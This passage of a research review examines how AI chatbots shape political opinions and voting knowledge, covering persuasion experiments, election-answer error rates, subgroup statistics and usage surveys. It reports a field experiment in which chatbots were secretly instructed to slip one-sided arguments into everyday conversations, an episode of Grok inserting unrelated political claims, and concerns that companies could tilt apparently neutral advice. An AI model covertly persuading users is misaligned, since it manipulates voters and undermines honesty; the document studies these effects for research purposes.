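Knowledge of AI is different from political knowledge, so a programmer who ignores the news may be more aware that chatbots can be biased than someone who follows politics closely. The finding about noticing bias differs from DiGiuseppe and Robison's result that a warning about bias made a chatbot less persuasive. The researchers in that experiment warned people before they talked with the chatbot, which may be more effective than people becoming suspicious halfway through.

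In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They found that the models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. A person who asks about a single policy could therefore get a much more partisan answer than the model's average suggests.

In one experiment, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The effect didn't vary with interest in politics, news consumption or familiarity with language models, although the researchers had expected some groups to move further than others.

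This result is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that unintended influence falls mainly on less engaged people. It also does not support the idea that experience with AI protects people, although people who use chatbots often may not understand how they fail. Political interest and news consumption are not direct measures of political knowledge, and the study could have missed a smaller difference. The result also conflicts somewhat with the smaller effects that Lin and colleagues found among politically involved people. Involved people may resist open campaigning for a candidate more than a chatbot's political leaning in an ordinary policy discussion.

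### Errors in answers about elections

Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* gives an idea of how often, comparing answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in autumn 2025 with answers from early 2026. Factual errors appeared in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in the first round, and in none of the 402 answers in the second.

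Many correct answers were incomplete. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. First-time voters may not realise that a name or a deadline is missing, whereas experienced voters may notice and will probably know where to check.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a stricter test that found more problems. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six chatbots voters' questions about ten states, several of which had recently changed their rules. Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The rest had the main facts right but omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline.

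In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. All six chatbots did worse in Spanish, so this inequality persisted in models current in mid-2026. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 82% of the time in Spanish, while four of the other five chatbots did so 61% to 66% of the time in English. Each chatbot answered each question only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

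A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot with these error rates might affect people with different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a less informed group knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions about an election, and a well-informed group knows 90. Everyone keeps the answers they know and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest. The chatbot is wrong 12% of the time in English and 18% in Spanish, regardless of which questions people already know.

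| Per 100 questions | Less informed | Well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before asking | 40 | 90 |
| Correct after asking in English | 92.8 | 98.8 |
| Wrong answers accepted in English | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted in Spanish | 10.8 | 1.8 |

A chatbot can both teach and mislead less informed people more than others. In English, the knowledge gap between the less and more informed groups shrinks from 50 questions to 6, but the less informed group accepts six times as many wrong answers because it relies on the chatbot for more answers.

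The table is based on the assumption that everyone gets answers of the same quality. The Spanish results show that quality differs across languages, but Spanish speakers aren't necessarily less informed or less educated, and the test didn't vary users' schooling. In the German simulation, Gemini's advice was about equally good for people with more and less education, but the model was not given their education level or questions phrased as they would have asked them. To find out whether less educated people get worse answers, researchers would need to let people ask about the same facts in their own words and check the replies.

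### Learning and manipulation

If a chatbot truthfully explains a tax proposal to two people and only one already understood it, the other has more reason to change their mind. Less informed people may therefore shift more because they learned more. The same shift could also result from false claims, or from true ones that the chatbot or its operator selected to favour one side.

Fact-checking identifies false claims but doesn't measure bias in which facts a chatbot's answers include. One way to measure that bias is to compare one-sided conversations with a balanced one. The ratings in this invented example are for a proposed tram line.

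| Average support out of 100 | Less informed | Well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50 | 50 |
| After hearing both sides | 56 | 51 |
| After hearing only arguments for the tram | 66 | 54 |
| After hearing only arguments against it | 42 | 48 |

Less informed people move by 6 points when they hear both sides, which is a reasonable estimate of what they learn. The chatbot that supports the tram moves them 10 points further than the balanced conversation does, and the one that opposes it leaves them 14 points below the balanced result. Those differences come from the choice of arguments, even if every argument is true. Well-informed people learn less from the balanced conversation, and one-sided conversations distort their views less.

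Many persuasion experiments, including the presidential one by Lin and colleagues, have no balanced conversation for comparison, so they can't separate these two parts of a shift. Even a balanced conversation is an imperfect standard, because someone has to decide which arguments deserve equal time.

Another standard is whether people end up closer to what they themselves want. Its advantage over comparing them with a simulated informed public is that it uses each person's own priorities, not those of better-informed people who resemble them. But the result can be mixed. The voter in the earlier example would gain 6 by following Gemini's advice and still miss 5. Such misses would just be errors if they were random, but when many of them favour the same party, they also shift the election result, even though most people who follow the advice are better off by their own standards.

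Atkinson and Saproza warn that companies could use apparently neutral advice to push voters towards particular parties. They found no evidence that Google intended Gemini's leaning, and suggest that it may come from how often each party appears in the training data. Intention matters when deciding whether to call the leaning manipulation, but an accidental leaning changes the vote of someone who can't see it just as much as a deliberate one.

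In experiments by Jones and colleagues, unsure participants accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones, which suggests that people's sense of having learned something is little help in telling accurate explanations from misleading ones. Less informed voters are likely to be unsure more often, so the two may feel much the same to them.

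## How far the subgroup comparisons can be trusted

Most chatbot experiments have enough participants to measure an average effect. Researchers then use the same participants to compare groups, such as people who are more and less involved in politics, but the sample can be far too small for that. Other features of the experiments can also make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

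### Why a difference is harder to measure than an average

An experiment's result depends partly on chance, which affects who takes part and which chatbot each person gets. The standard error measures how far this chance typically moves an estimate from the truth. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, compares the standard error of an average effect with that of the difference in effect between two groups.

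Suppose N people take part, and half of them talk with a persuasive chatbot while the other half have a placebo conversation. Let σ be the standard deviation of ratings within each group. An average over n people has a standard error of σ/√n, and when a researcher subtracts one average from another, the squared standard errors add up. The average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each:

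**Standard error of the average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N**

If the researcher also divides everyone into equal halves by quiz score, the difference between the two halves' treatment effects depends on four averages of N/4 people each:

**Standard error of the difference = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N**

The difference in effect between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. If a chatbot moves one half by 30 points and the other by 10, the difference equals the average effect of 20, and detecting it as reliably as the average takes four times the sample. If the chatbot moves them by 25 and 15, the difference is only half the average effect, and detecting it takes sixteen times the sample.

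Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero. In the American presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, the gap between opposed chatbots was 2.88 points, with a standard error of 0.44. If the sample were split into two equal halves, the difference in this gap between them would have a standard error of about 0.88, so the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would be about 2.5 points.

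The experiment's own data confirm the doubling. About half the participants discussed policy and half discussed personal qualities, and the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.88. The next table applies the same precision to a comparison by political knowledge.

| How far the less informed half moves, relative to the other half | Gap between opposed chatbots in each half | Chance of detecting the difference with 2,306 people | People needed for 80% power |
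|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3.2 and 2.6 | 11% | 34,000 |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 and 2.3 | 26% | 10,500 |
| 2 times | 3.8 and 1.9 | 59% | 3,800 |
| 2.5 times | 4.1 and 1.6 | 80% | 2,300 |

The estimates for the other two countries are not much more precise relative to the size of the effect. To detect a difference with 80% power, one half of the sample would have to move about 2.1 times as far as the other in Canada and 2.8 times as far in Poland. Lin and colleagues report no evidence of a difference by education, but they could have missed a fairly large one.

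Small differences are even harder to detect when the groups are unequal in size. If "less informed" means the bottom tenth of the American sample, the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.5 points to about 4.1.

Small samples also exaggerate the differences between subgroups that reach statistical significance. An experiment with 80% power to detect its average effect has only about 10% power to detect a subgroup difference half that size. The few such experiments that find a significant difference do so only because chance has inflated it, and their estimates will be more than three times too large on average.

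Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 76,977 people, enough to measure a gain of only 0.43 points from giving chatbots personal information about the user (interval 0.22 to 0.64). If an experiment of that size included a knowledge quiz, it could reveal gaps between more and less informed people that the election experiments would miss.

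Small average effects are a greater obstacle. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. If 3,160 participants gave 80% power to detect that average effect, detecting a subgroup difference half as large with the same power would require about 50,000.

### Problems that exaggerate a gap

Someone who already rates a candidate at 100 can't move any higher, which is called a ceiling effect. In *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues report that most American participants who initially favoured the chatbot's candidate were at or very near the end of the scale. If well-informed people hold more fixed views, the ceiling will reduce their measured response more than other people's.

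Suppose each chatbot would move everyone 3 points toward its candidate if the scale allowed it. Among people who start near the middle, the two chatbots would then produce scores 6 points apart. Among people who start at either end, the gap would be only 3 points, because only the opposing chatbot can move them. If 60% of well-informed people and 30% of less informed people start at an end and the rest start near the middle, the measured gaps are 4.2 and 5.1 points. The less informed then seem more persuadable even though everyone responds equally.

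Hackenburg and colleagues limited this ceiling problem in one part of their research by choosing ten issues with moderate public support. Researchers can also analyze only people whose chatbot argued against their starting position, since all of them have room to move. The ceiling matters less for predicting an election, because a supporter at 100 would vote the same way if they became more enthusiastic.

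Testing many traits and reporting only the few that stand out also exaggerates gaps. If 19 independent traits made no difference, a researcher who tested each at the usual 5% level would have a 62% chance of at least one significant result. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a researcher who gets a disappointing result, then divides the sample by father's age and finds a significant result.

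Data Colada also warns against concluding that two groups differ because an effect is statistically significant in one but not the other. If the effects are 1.3 and 1.1 points, each with a standard error of 0.62, only the larger is significant, but they differ by only 0.2 points. Similar caution applies to the contrast Taber and Lodge found between their most and least knowledgeable students, because each group had only about 40 to 45 people.

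The causal forests in the election experiments carry the same risk. The referee who objected to treating them as confirmation also asked the researchers to correct for the number of tests. Lin and colleagues added q-values, which estimate the share of false alarms to expect among results at least as strong. After the correction, one subgroup comparison, between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics, was no longer significant, and the researchers deleted a sentence about what the difference might mean.

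A correction like this depends on which tests researchers pool. The referee also doubted the difference between conversations about policy and those about personal qualities, but its q-value (0.022) is lower than its uncorrected p-value (0.035). The q-value can be lower because the method estimates that few results are false positives when most results in the set are very strong. But a strong average effect provides little evidence about whether a marginal difference between groups is real.

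Lin and colleagues consistently found smaller effects among politically involved people across their experiments. This repetition makes chance a less likely explanation for the direction of the difference, but its size remains uncertain.

### Problems that hide a gap

A five-question quiz puts some people in the wrong group, because some guess correctly and others forget answers they normally know. Suppose a chatbot moves less informed people by 4 points and well-informed people by 2, and the quiz misplaces 20% of each half. The low-scoring group then moves by 3.6 points and the high-scoring group by 2.4. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many people.

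A reader commenting on *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* argues that even sixteen is too optimistic, because researchers seldom measure traits or treatments without error. Studies that use a substitute for knowledge, such as political involvement, put still more people in the wrong group. The gap between less and more knowledgeable people could therefore be larger than the gap Lin and colleagues found between less and more involved people. It could also be smaller, if involved people resist persuasion because of party loyalty.

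Online panels may include few people at the very bottom of the knowledge scale. Lin and colleagues recruited their American participants through Prolific and CloudConnect, which are paid research panels. Self-rated interest in politics averaged 60.9 out of 100 in the American sample, 58.7 in the Canadian one and 64.2 in the Polish one, but these averages don't show how many very uninterested people took part. Hackenburg and colleagues also used Prolific, and they excluded anyone who failed a writing test, which could easily have removed some of the least informed.

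If persuasion increases steadily as knowledge falls, a panel without the least informed people understates the gap in persuasion between low- and high-knowledge groups. In Zaller's theory, however, the least informed may not follow the argument well enough to be persuaded. Leaving them out would then make the low-knowledge group look more persuadable than it is.

Lin and colleagues also accept that people who join panels and choose studies about AI may respond more than others. This would raise the average effect, but it would change the gap between the two groups only if it applied more to one than the other.

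### Problems that can do either

Some participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Less informed people may do so more readily because they have weaker opinions to defend, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. But well-informed people may be better at guessing the purpose of the study, which would shrink the gap. Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, but anyone who rates the same candidates before and after a conversation can probably guess that the researchers are measuring whether it changed their views.

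*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives indirect evidence that a wish to please doesn't explain most of the persuasion. In this experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. People who wanted to please should have shifted their views more once they knew its aim, although others may have resisted because they disliked being targeted.

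*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real British petitions and donations to measure the effect of talking with a chatbot. These actions are harder to fake than ratings, but the researchers compared people by their earlier support for the petition, which doesn't show whether less informed people were more likely to act.

More and less informed people may also have different conversations with the same chatbot. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both talk with a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll replies with an insult and makes it worse. Random assignment shows the effect of giving people that chatbot, but the two did not experience the same rudeness.

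Someone who knows the details of a tax proposal may draw better arguments out of a chatbot than someone who writes "I'm not sure". Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could also stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, so a keen participant could receive far more information. A gap between groups may therefore reflect what the chatbot told them as well as how they responded to it.

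Less informed people may change their views more because they are easier to persuade or because their conversations with the model go differently. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving everyone the same text. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message from GPT-4o and found that a conversation with the same model was 41% more persuasive. If less informed people changed their views more than others after a conversation but not after reading a fixed message, the difference would probably come from the exchange itself. Differences between conversations still matter for predicting the effect of a real chatbot.

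### Why a moderator is not a cause

Even a large and precisely estimated gap wouldn't show that ignorance of politics makes people easier to persuade. *At the nexus of observational and experimental research* (2017) explains that when researchers measure a moderator instead of assigning it, their experiment takes on the problems of an observational study.

Age and trust in AI could distort comparisons between more and less informed participants, because younger people and people who trusted AI seemed to respond more in the election experiments. Such a comparison will overstate the effect of knowledge if less informed participants are younger and more trusting of AI, and understate it if they trust AI less.

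A statistical model that includes age must also let the chatbot's effect vary with age. Otherwise, differences in persuasion that come from age will still appear to come from knowledge. Researchers can make this adjustment only for traits they have measured.

Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, uses "causal moderation" only for cases where changing the moderator would change the treatment effect. The usual comparison between groups does not reliably estimate that change, so we can't use it to predict whether teaching low scorers more about politics would change AI's influence on them.

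Fu and Slough (2026) show in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* that differences between groups also can't establish how a treatment works without a further assumption, which researchers usually leave unstated. For instance, a gap between more and less knowledgeable people supports Taber and Lodge's account only if knowledge reduces persuasion by supplying counterarguments, not by making people more certain.

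### An experiment that would test the cause

To find out whether knowledge protects people, researchers would have to change it at random before the persuasive conversation. An experiment about the tram line could work like this:

1. Participants take a knowledge quiz and rate their support for the tram, their certainty and their trust in AI.
2. A random half receive a balanced lesson on the city's transport and budget. The rest receive an equally long lesson on gardening.
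3. Everyone takes a short test, which shows whether the transport lesson worked.
4. Within each half, a second random draw decides who talks with a chatbot that argues for the tram and who has a placebo conversation.
5. Everyone rates the tram again.

The results might look like this:

| Lesson | Support after the placebo chat | Support after the tram chat | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 40 | 50 | 10 |
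| Transport and budget | 43 | 49 | 6 |

The transport lesson alone raises support by 3 points through ordinary learning. It also reduces the chatbot's effect from 10 points to 6. The researchers assigned the lesson at random, so differences in age, trust in AI or party loyalty can't explain the 4-point reduction.

The researchers should compare people by the lesson they received, not by their test score afterwards. People who learn a lot from a lesson may also differ in other ways from people who learn little, so grouping them by score would bring back the original problem.

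A third group could receive a lesson on how government works. If only the transport lesson reduced the chatbot's effect, that would suggest that knowledge of the subject protects people. If the government lesson also reduced it, that would suggest that general political knowledge protects people even without knowledge of the subject. The initial quiz scores would also show whether the lessons help the least informed people most.

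If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 4-point reduction with 80% power requires about 3,100 people across the four groups in total, or about 4,700 with the government lesson added. Detecting a 2-point reduction would require four times as many.

A lesson could still affect persuasion in other ways, for example by making people more confident or more suspicious. The chatbot conversation would also have to come soon after the lesson, since the California voters in the BallotBot experiment lost their advantage in knowledge within a week. And an hour of teaching can't reproduce the habits and loyalties of someone who has followed politics for twenty years, so if the lesson had no effect, researchers could conclude only that this amount of teaching doesn't protect people.

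## Who meets political content from AI in ordinary use

Outside an experiment, people choose what to ask a chatbot about. Velez and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving thousands of voters a chatbot for everyday use and secretly instructing some of the chatbots to argue about one policy.

Their experiment measures how often a political argument reaches people in ordinary use, but it shows little about who those people are. The best evidence on that comes from usage records and surveys.

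### The eight-week field experiment

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot platform they had built. The platform could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and users could import their preferences from other chatbots. In all, 4,423 people enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to complete tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

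The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the person was already talking about something like jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

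Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have a settled opinion on it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally when people talk about money and work. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topic.

| Shift toward the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
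|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a hypothetical ballot on $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is about a tenth of the overt one. It barely passes the preregistered one-sided significance test, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment period detected an effect.

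Some people also noticed. On a five-point scale, the stealth group rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased than the control group did, and was about 0.14 points less willing to keep using it.

### Why more exposure did not bring more persuasion

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only about a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes raised the proportion to 60% by the end, but the other 40% never saw a basic income mentioned. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks without the changes.

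Low exposure explains only part of the weak effect. Some of the mentions were too neutral or hedged to count as arguments. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations, its effect on the people it reached is the average effect divided by that share:

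**Effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations**

Full exposure would therefore have roughly doubled the effect. Even then, the overt conversation would have been about five times as persuasive, so most of the difference comes from how little the stealth arguments persuaded the people who encountered them.

One likely reason is that the arguments were so short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming a basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main problem, since a hidden instruction persuaded people when the whole conversation was about the subject. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, and secretly told half of the chatbots to argue that it benefits mental health and the other half to give a balanced account. The one-sided instruction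 moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations.

That effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction. Fading probably weakened the basic income result too. The final survey measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, but many people took it days or weeks after their last stealth argument. The average effect was 0.099 among the 24% of respondents who had given the chatbot an opening to mention a basic income in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had given it one in the previous week. These people chose when to talk about such topics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

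Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who encountered more arguments changed their views more. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. They used this prediction because people who talk a lot about economics differ from people who don't, so comparing people by the number of arguments they actually encountered would have been misleading. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded than the second.

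This makes sense if the effect of an argument fades within days, because the total over eight weeks would then matter less than whether the person saw one recently. Alternatively, people who often discuss jobs and taxes may already have firmer views on economic policy. In Zaller's terms, they would receive more messages and accept fewer of them.

The result is also too imprecise to show that extra exposure has no effect. Participants in the stealth group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations each. If every conversation had the same small effect, the most exposed third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the least exposed third. With roughly 850 respondents in each third, the standard error of that difference is about 0.044, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference that small.

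### Who took part and which groups the researchers compared

The experiment doesn't show how less informed people responded, which makes it much less useful here. Velez and colleagues planned in advance to compare 17 subgroups. Effects were larger among the heaviest users of the platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study. People who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 standard deviations and people who didn't moved by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance, as could most of the others.

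The researchers describe no political knowledge quiz. They asked about political interest before the treatment and used the answers to check that the three groups were alike, but their discussion of the results does not report separate effects for more and less interested people. Such a comparison would reveal little about stealth persuasion anyway, because the average effect is so small.

The overt conversation would allow a far better test. Its effect is large and precisely estimated, so dividing participants into equal halves by political interest should reveal a difference if one half moved about 1.5 times as far as the other. Few other chatbot experiments could detect a ratio that small.

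They did compare people by their starting position, with mixed results. In the stealth group, people who had opposed a basic income moved further than people who had supported it (0.057 versus 0.022). After the overt conversation, supporters moved further (0.42 versus 0.22). The chatbot worked in arguments for a basic income more easily than arguments against one, and often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it, which may explain why supporters moved so little in the stealth group.

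The sample was also more politically active than the electorate, as official voting records show.

| | All registered voters in the three states | People invited | People in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in 2024 | 72.2% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Voted in 2022 | 48.2% | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Registered Democrats | 39.3% | 43.1% | 51.5% |
| Registered Republicans | 31.3% | 26.3% | 16.4% |

The people invited had voted about as often as other registered voters, so the difference arose because politically active people were more likely to join and stay. Participants rated their political interest at about 3.3 on a 1-to-4 scale. Americans who aren't registered to vote could not take part.

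Even in this group, politics seldom came up. A search for terms such as the names of candidates and ballot measures classified 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) as about the November midterm elections. That is fewer than one for every two participants over eight weeks, so more than half of them never raised the midterms in a way the search could detect. Abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

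### How often people discuss politics with Claude

Participants knew they were in a study and had an incentive to keep talking, so records from a commercial chatbot are a useful check. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives results for 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

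| Subject of the conversation | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| A request for advice on whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | Not given |

In September, about 1,275 of the 250,000 conversations were about elections or voting, and about 25 included a request for a voting recommendation. Most people who raised the election wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

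*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent study of public data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May, found a similar pattern. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same as home furnishing, and ranked 66th among 189 topics. Only 3% of these conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. The share is far below September's 5.75%, probably largely because the spring data include only conversations mainly about politics, whereas the September figure includes any that touch on a social issue or a public policy.

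Elections increase political use of AI. Eight states with enough data held congressional primaries in May, and 22 others held theirs later. Between April and May, the political share of conversations rose by about 0.1 percentage points more in the eight states than in the 22, an increase of roughly 20%. Related topics such as personal finance and geopolitics did not rise similarly. According to the analysis, primaries generally attract only the most engaged citizens, which suggests but does not prove that engaged people account for much of the increase.

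These records describe conversations and don't measure how much each person knows about politics or whether they vote, so they can't show what kinds of people are exposed. They also don't show how many people are involved. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week and 51 of the 10,000 are about an election, those 51 could come from 51 people asking once each or from six people who talk about little else.

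The field experiment suggests that such conversations cluster among some users. The chatbot mentioned a basic income about 2.2 times per participant in the stealth group. If those mentions had been spread randomly, nearly nine in ten participants would have seen at least one, but only six in ten did. Participants differed in how often they gave the chatbot an opening, and some never did. If election conversations cluster in the same way, the small share of conversations about elections may come from an even smaller share of users.

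Claude's users may also be unusual. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, but at most about one in ten used Claude. The most common requests to Claude concern business and schoolwork, so its users could easily raise politics more or less often than other people.

### Testing whether the engaged ask most

Velez and colleagues suggest that the people who raise politics with chatbots are mostly politically engaged. They draw partly on Markus Prior's 2007 book *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, which argues that a wider choice of media increases inequality in political involvement. When people can watch or read anything, those who find politics dull can avoid it. A chatbot gives them more freedom to do so than television did, since it will discuss whatever they like.

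The most direct evidence comes from surveys about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in an international survey said they used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested. It was also above average among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who tend to follow the news more closely.

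American surveys give similar overall levels but less detail on interest. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% did so rarely and 75% never did. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 13% used chatbots to get news. Pew worded the two questions differently, so the figures can't show whether use rose or fell. According to the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's latest data showed no growth in weekly use for news in the United States or Britain.

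A poll on voting also suggests that less committed people ask chatbots less. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Overall, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to.

| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely interested in news | Uses chatbots for news weekly | 19% |
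| Not very interested in news | Uses chatbots for news weekly | 7% |
| Youngest adults | Uses chatbots for news weekly | 17% |
| Oldest adults | Uses chatbots for news weekly | 5% |
| Supporters of a party's congressional candidates | Likely to ask a chatbot about candidates | 15% (Democrats), 17% (Republicans) |
| Undecided voters | Likely to ask a chatbot about candidates | 9% |
| Voters under 35 | Likely to ask a chatbot about candidates | 21% |
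| Voters over 65 | Likely to ask a chatbot about candidates | 8% |

Age differences weaken the engaged-user argument. Younger adults generally vote less and know less about politics than older ones, yet they are about three times as likely to use chatbots for news or to plan to ask them about candidates. They may simply use chatbots more for everything. Among American adults, 66% of those under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over.

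Income is the closest substitute for education in Pew's breakdown. Among upper-income adults, 66% use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. People who don't use chatbots can't discuss politics with them, so this gap limits exposure among poorer and probably less educated people, whatever their interests. The typical user who asks about politics could therefore be a young graduate who follows the news, but the published figures cover each trait separately, so they can't confirm that these traits occur together.

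People who are less interested in news can make up most of those who use chatbots for it, even if they do so at a lower rate. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are extremely interested in news and use chatbots for it at the 19% rate, while the other 800 do so at the 7% rate. That gives 38 extremely interested users and 56 others. The less interested would be 80% of the town and about 60% of the users, so they would be underrepresented among the people exposed but still the majority.

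The voters whom journalists interview tend to fit the argument too. The Los Angeles Democrat in The Philadelphia Inquirer's story asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups before deciding how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but prefers a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to Donald Trump's movement. Someone with such a clear rule evidently cares about politics. Still, reporters looking for people who use AI to decide how to vote are likely to find enthusiasts first.

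On balance, the evidence supports Velez and colleagues on news and planned use, and the clearest figures show exposure two to three times as high among the most interested. The evidence is weaker than it looks because every survey relies on self-reports, and the Reuters Institute warns that faulty memory and a wish to give respectable answers can distort such data. People with no interest in politics are also less likely to answer a survey about it. The Change Research poll was conducted online and asked about intentions six months before the election.

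None of these surveys tested political knowledge, and chatbots may appeal to people who want to follow events but find them hard to understand. In the Reuters Institute's data, 30% of those who used chatbots for news did so to make the news easier to understand.

Velez and colleagues have most of the data needed for a better test. They know how interested in politics each participant was at the start and which later conversations were about the midterms. Comparing the two would show directly whether interested people raised the election more often, at least among registered voters willing to join a study.

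### Political content without political interest

People can also read AI-written political content without consulting a chatbot, probably most often through search engines. In the Pew survey reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, compared with 49% who used chatbots. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters said they were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as said they were likely to use a chatbot.

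It is unclear how many of those searches produce an AI summary. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches its summaries off for some kinds of news search, particularly on breaking news, but shows them for background questions. Self-reports are especially unreliable here, since another 10% of adults in the Pew survey weren't sure whether they had read an AI summary, and others may have read one without realising it.

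Searching takes less commitment than a political conversation with a chatbot, but it still takes some curiosity. Undecided voters in the Change Research poll were less likely than other voters to seek information through each channel in the survey, including search. AI summaries should therefore reach many more people than chatbots do, but without closing the gap between people who are interested in politics and people who aren't.

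Curiosity about politics can also be brief. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 90% of Americans said they had heard about the results, and that most had looked for them rather than just come across them. A large event evidently prompts people who don't normally follow politics to look something up, though in this case they did so too late for it to affect their votes.

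Chatbots can also raise politics themselves. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Users can be exposed this way without any interest in politics, so low-information citizens who use the chatbot could be reached as easily as anyone else. But Grok's remarks were so out of place that they quickly became a news story. The field experiment's chatbot raised politics only when the conversation gave it a natural opening, which made the political content harder to notice but left 40% of people unexposed.

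Campaigns have yet another route, since they can send AI-written text messages to people who never asked for them.

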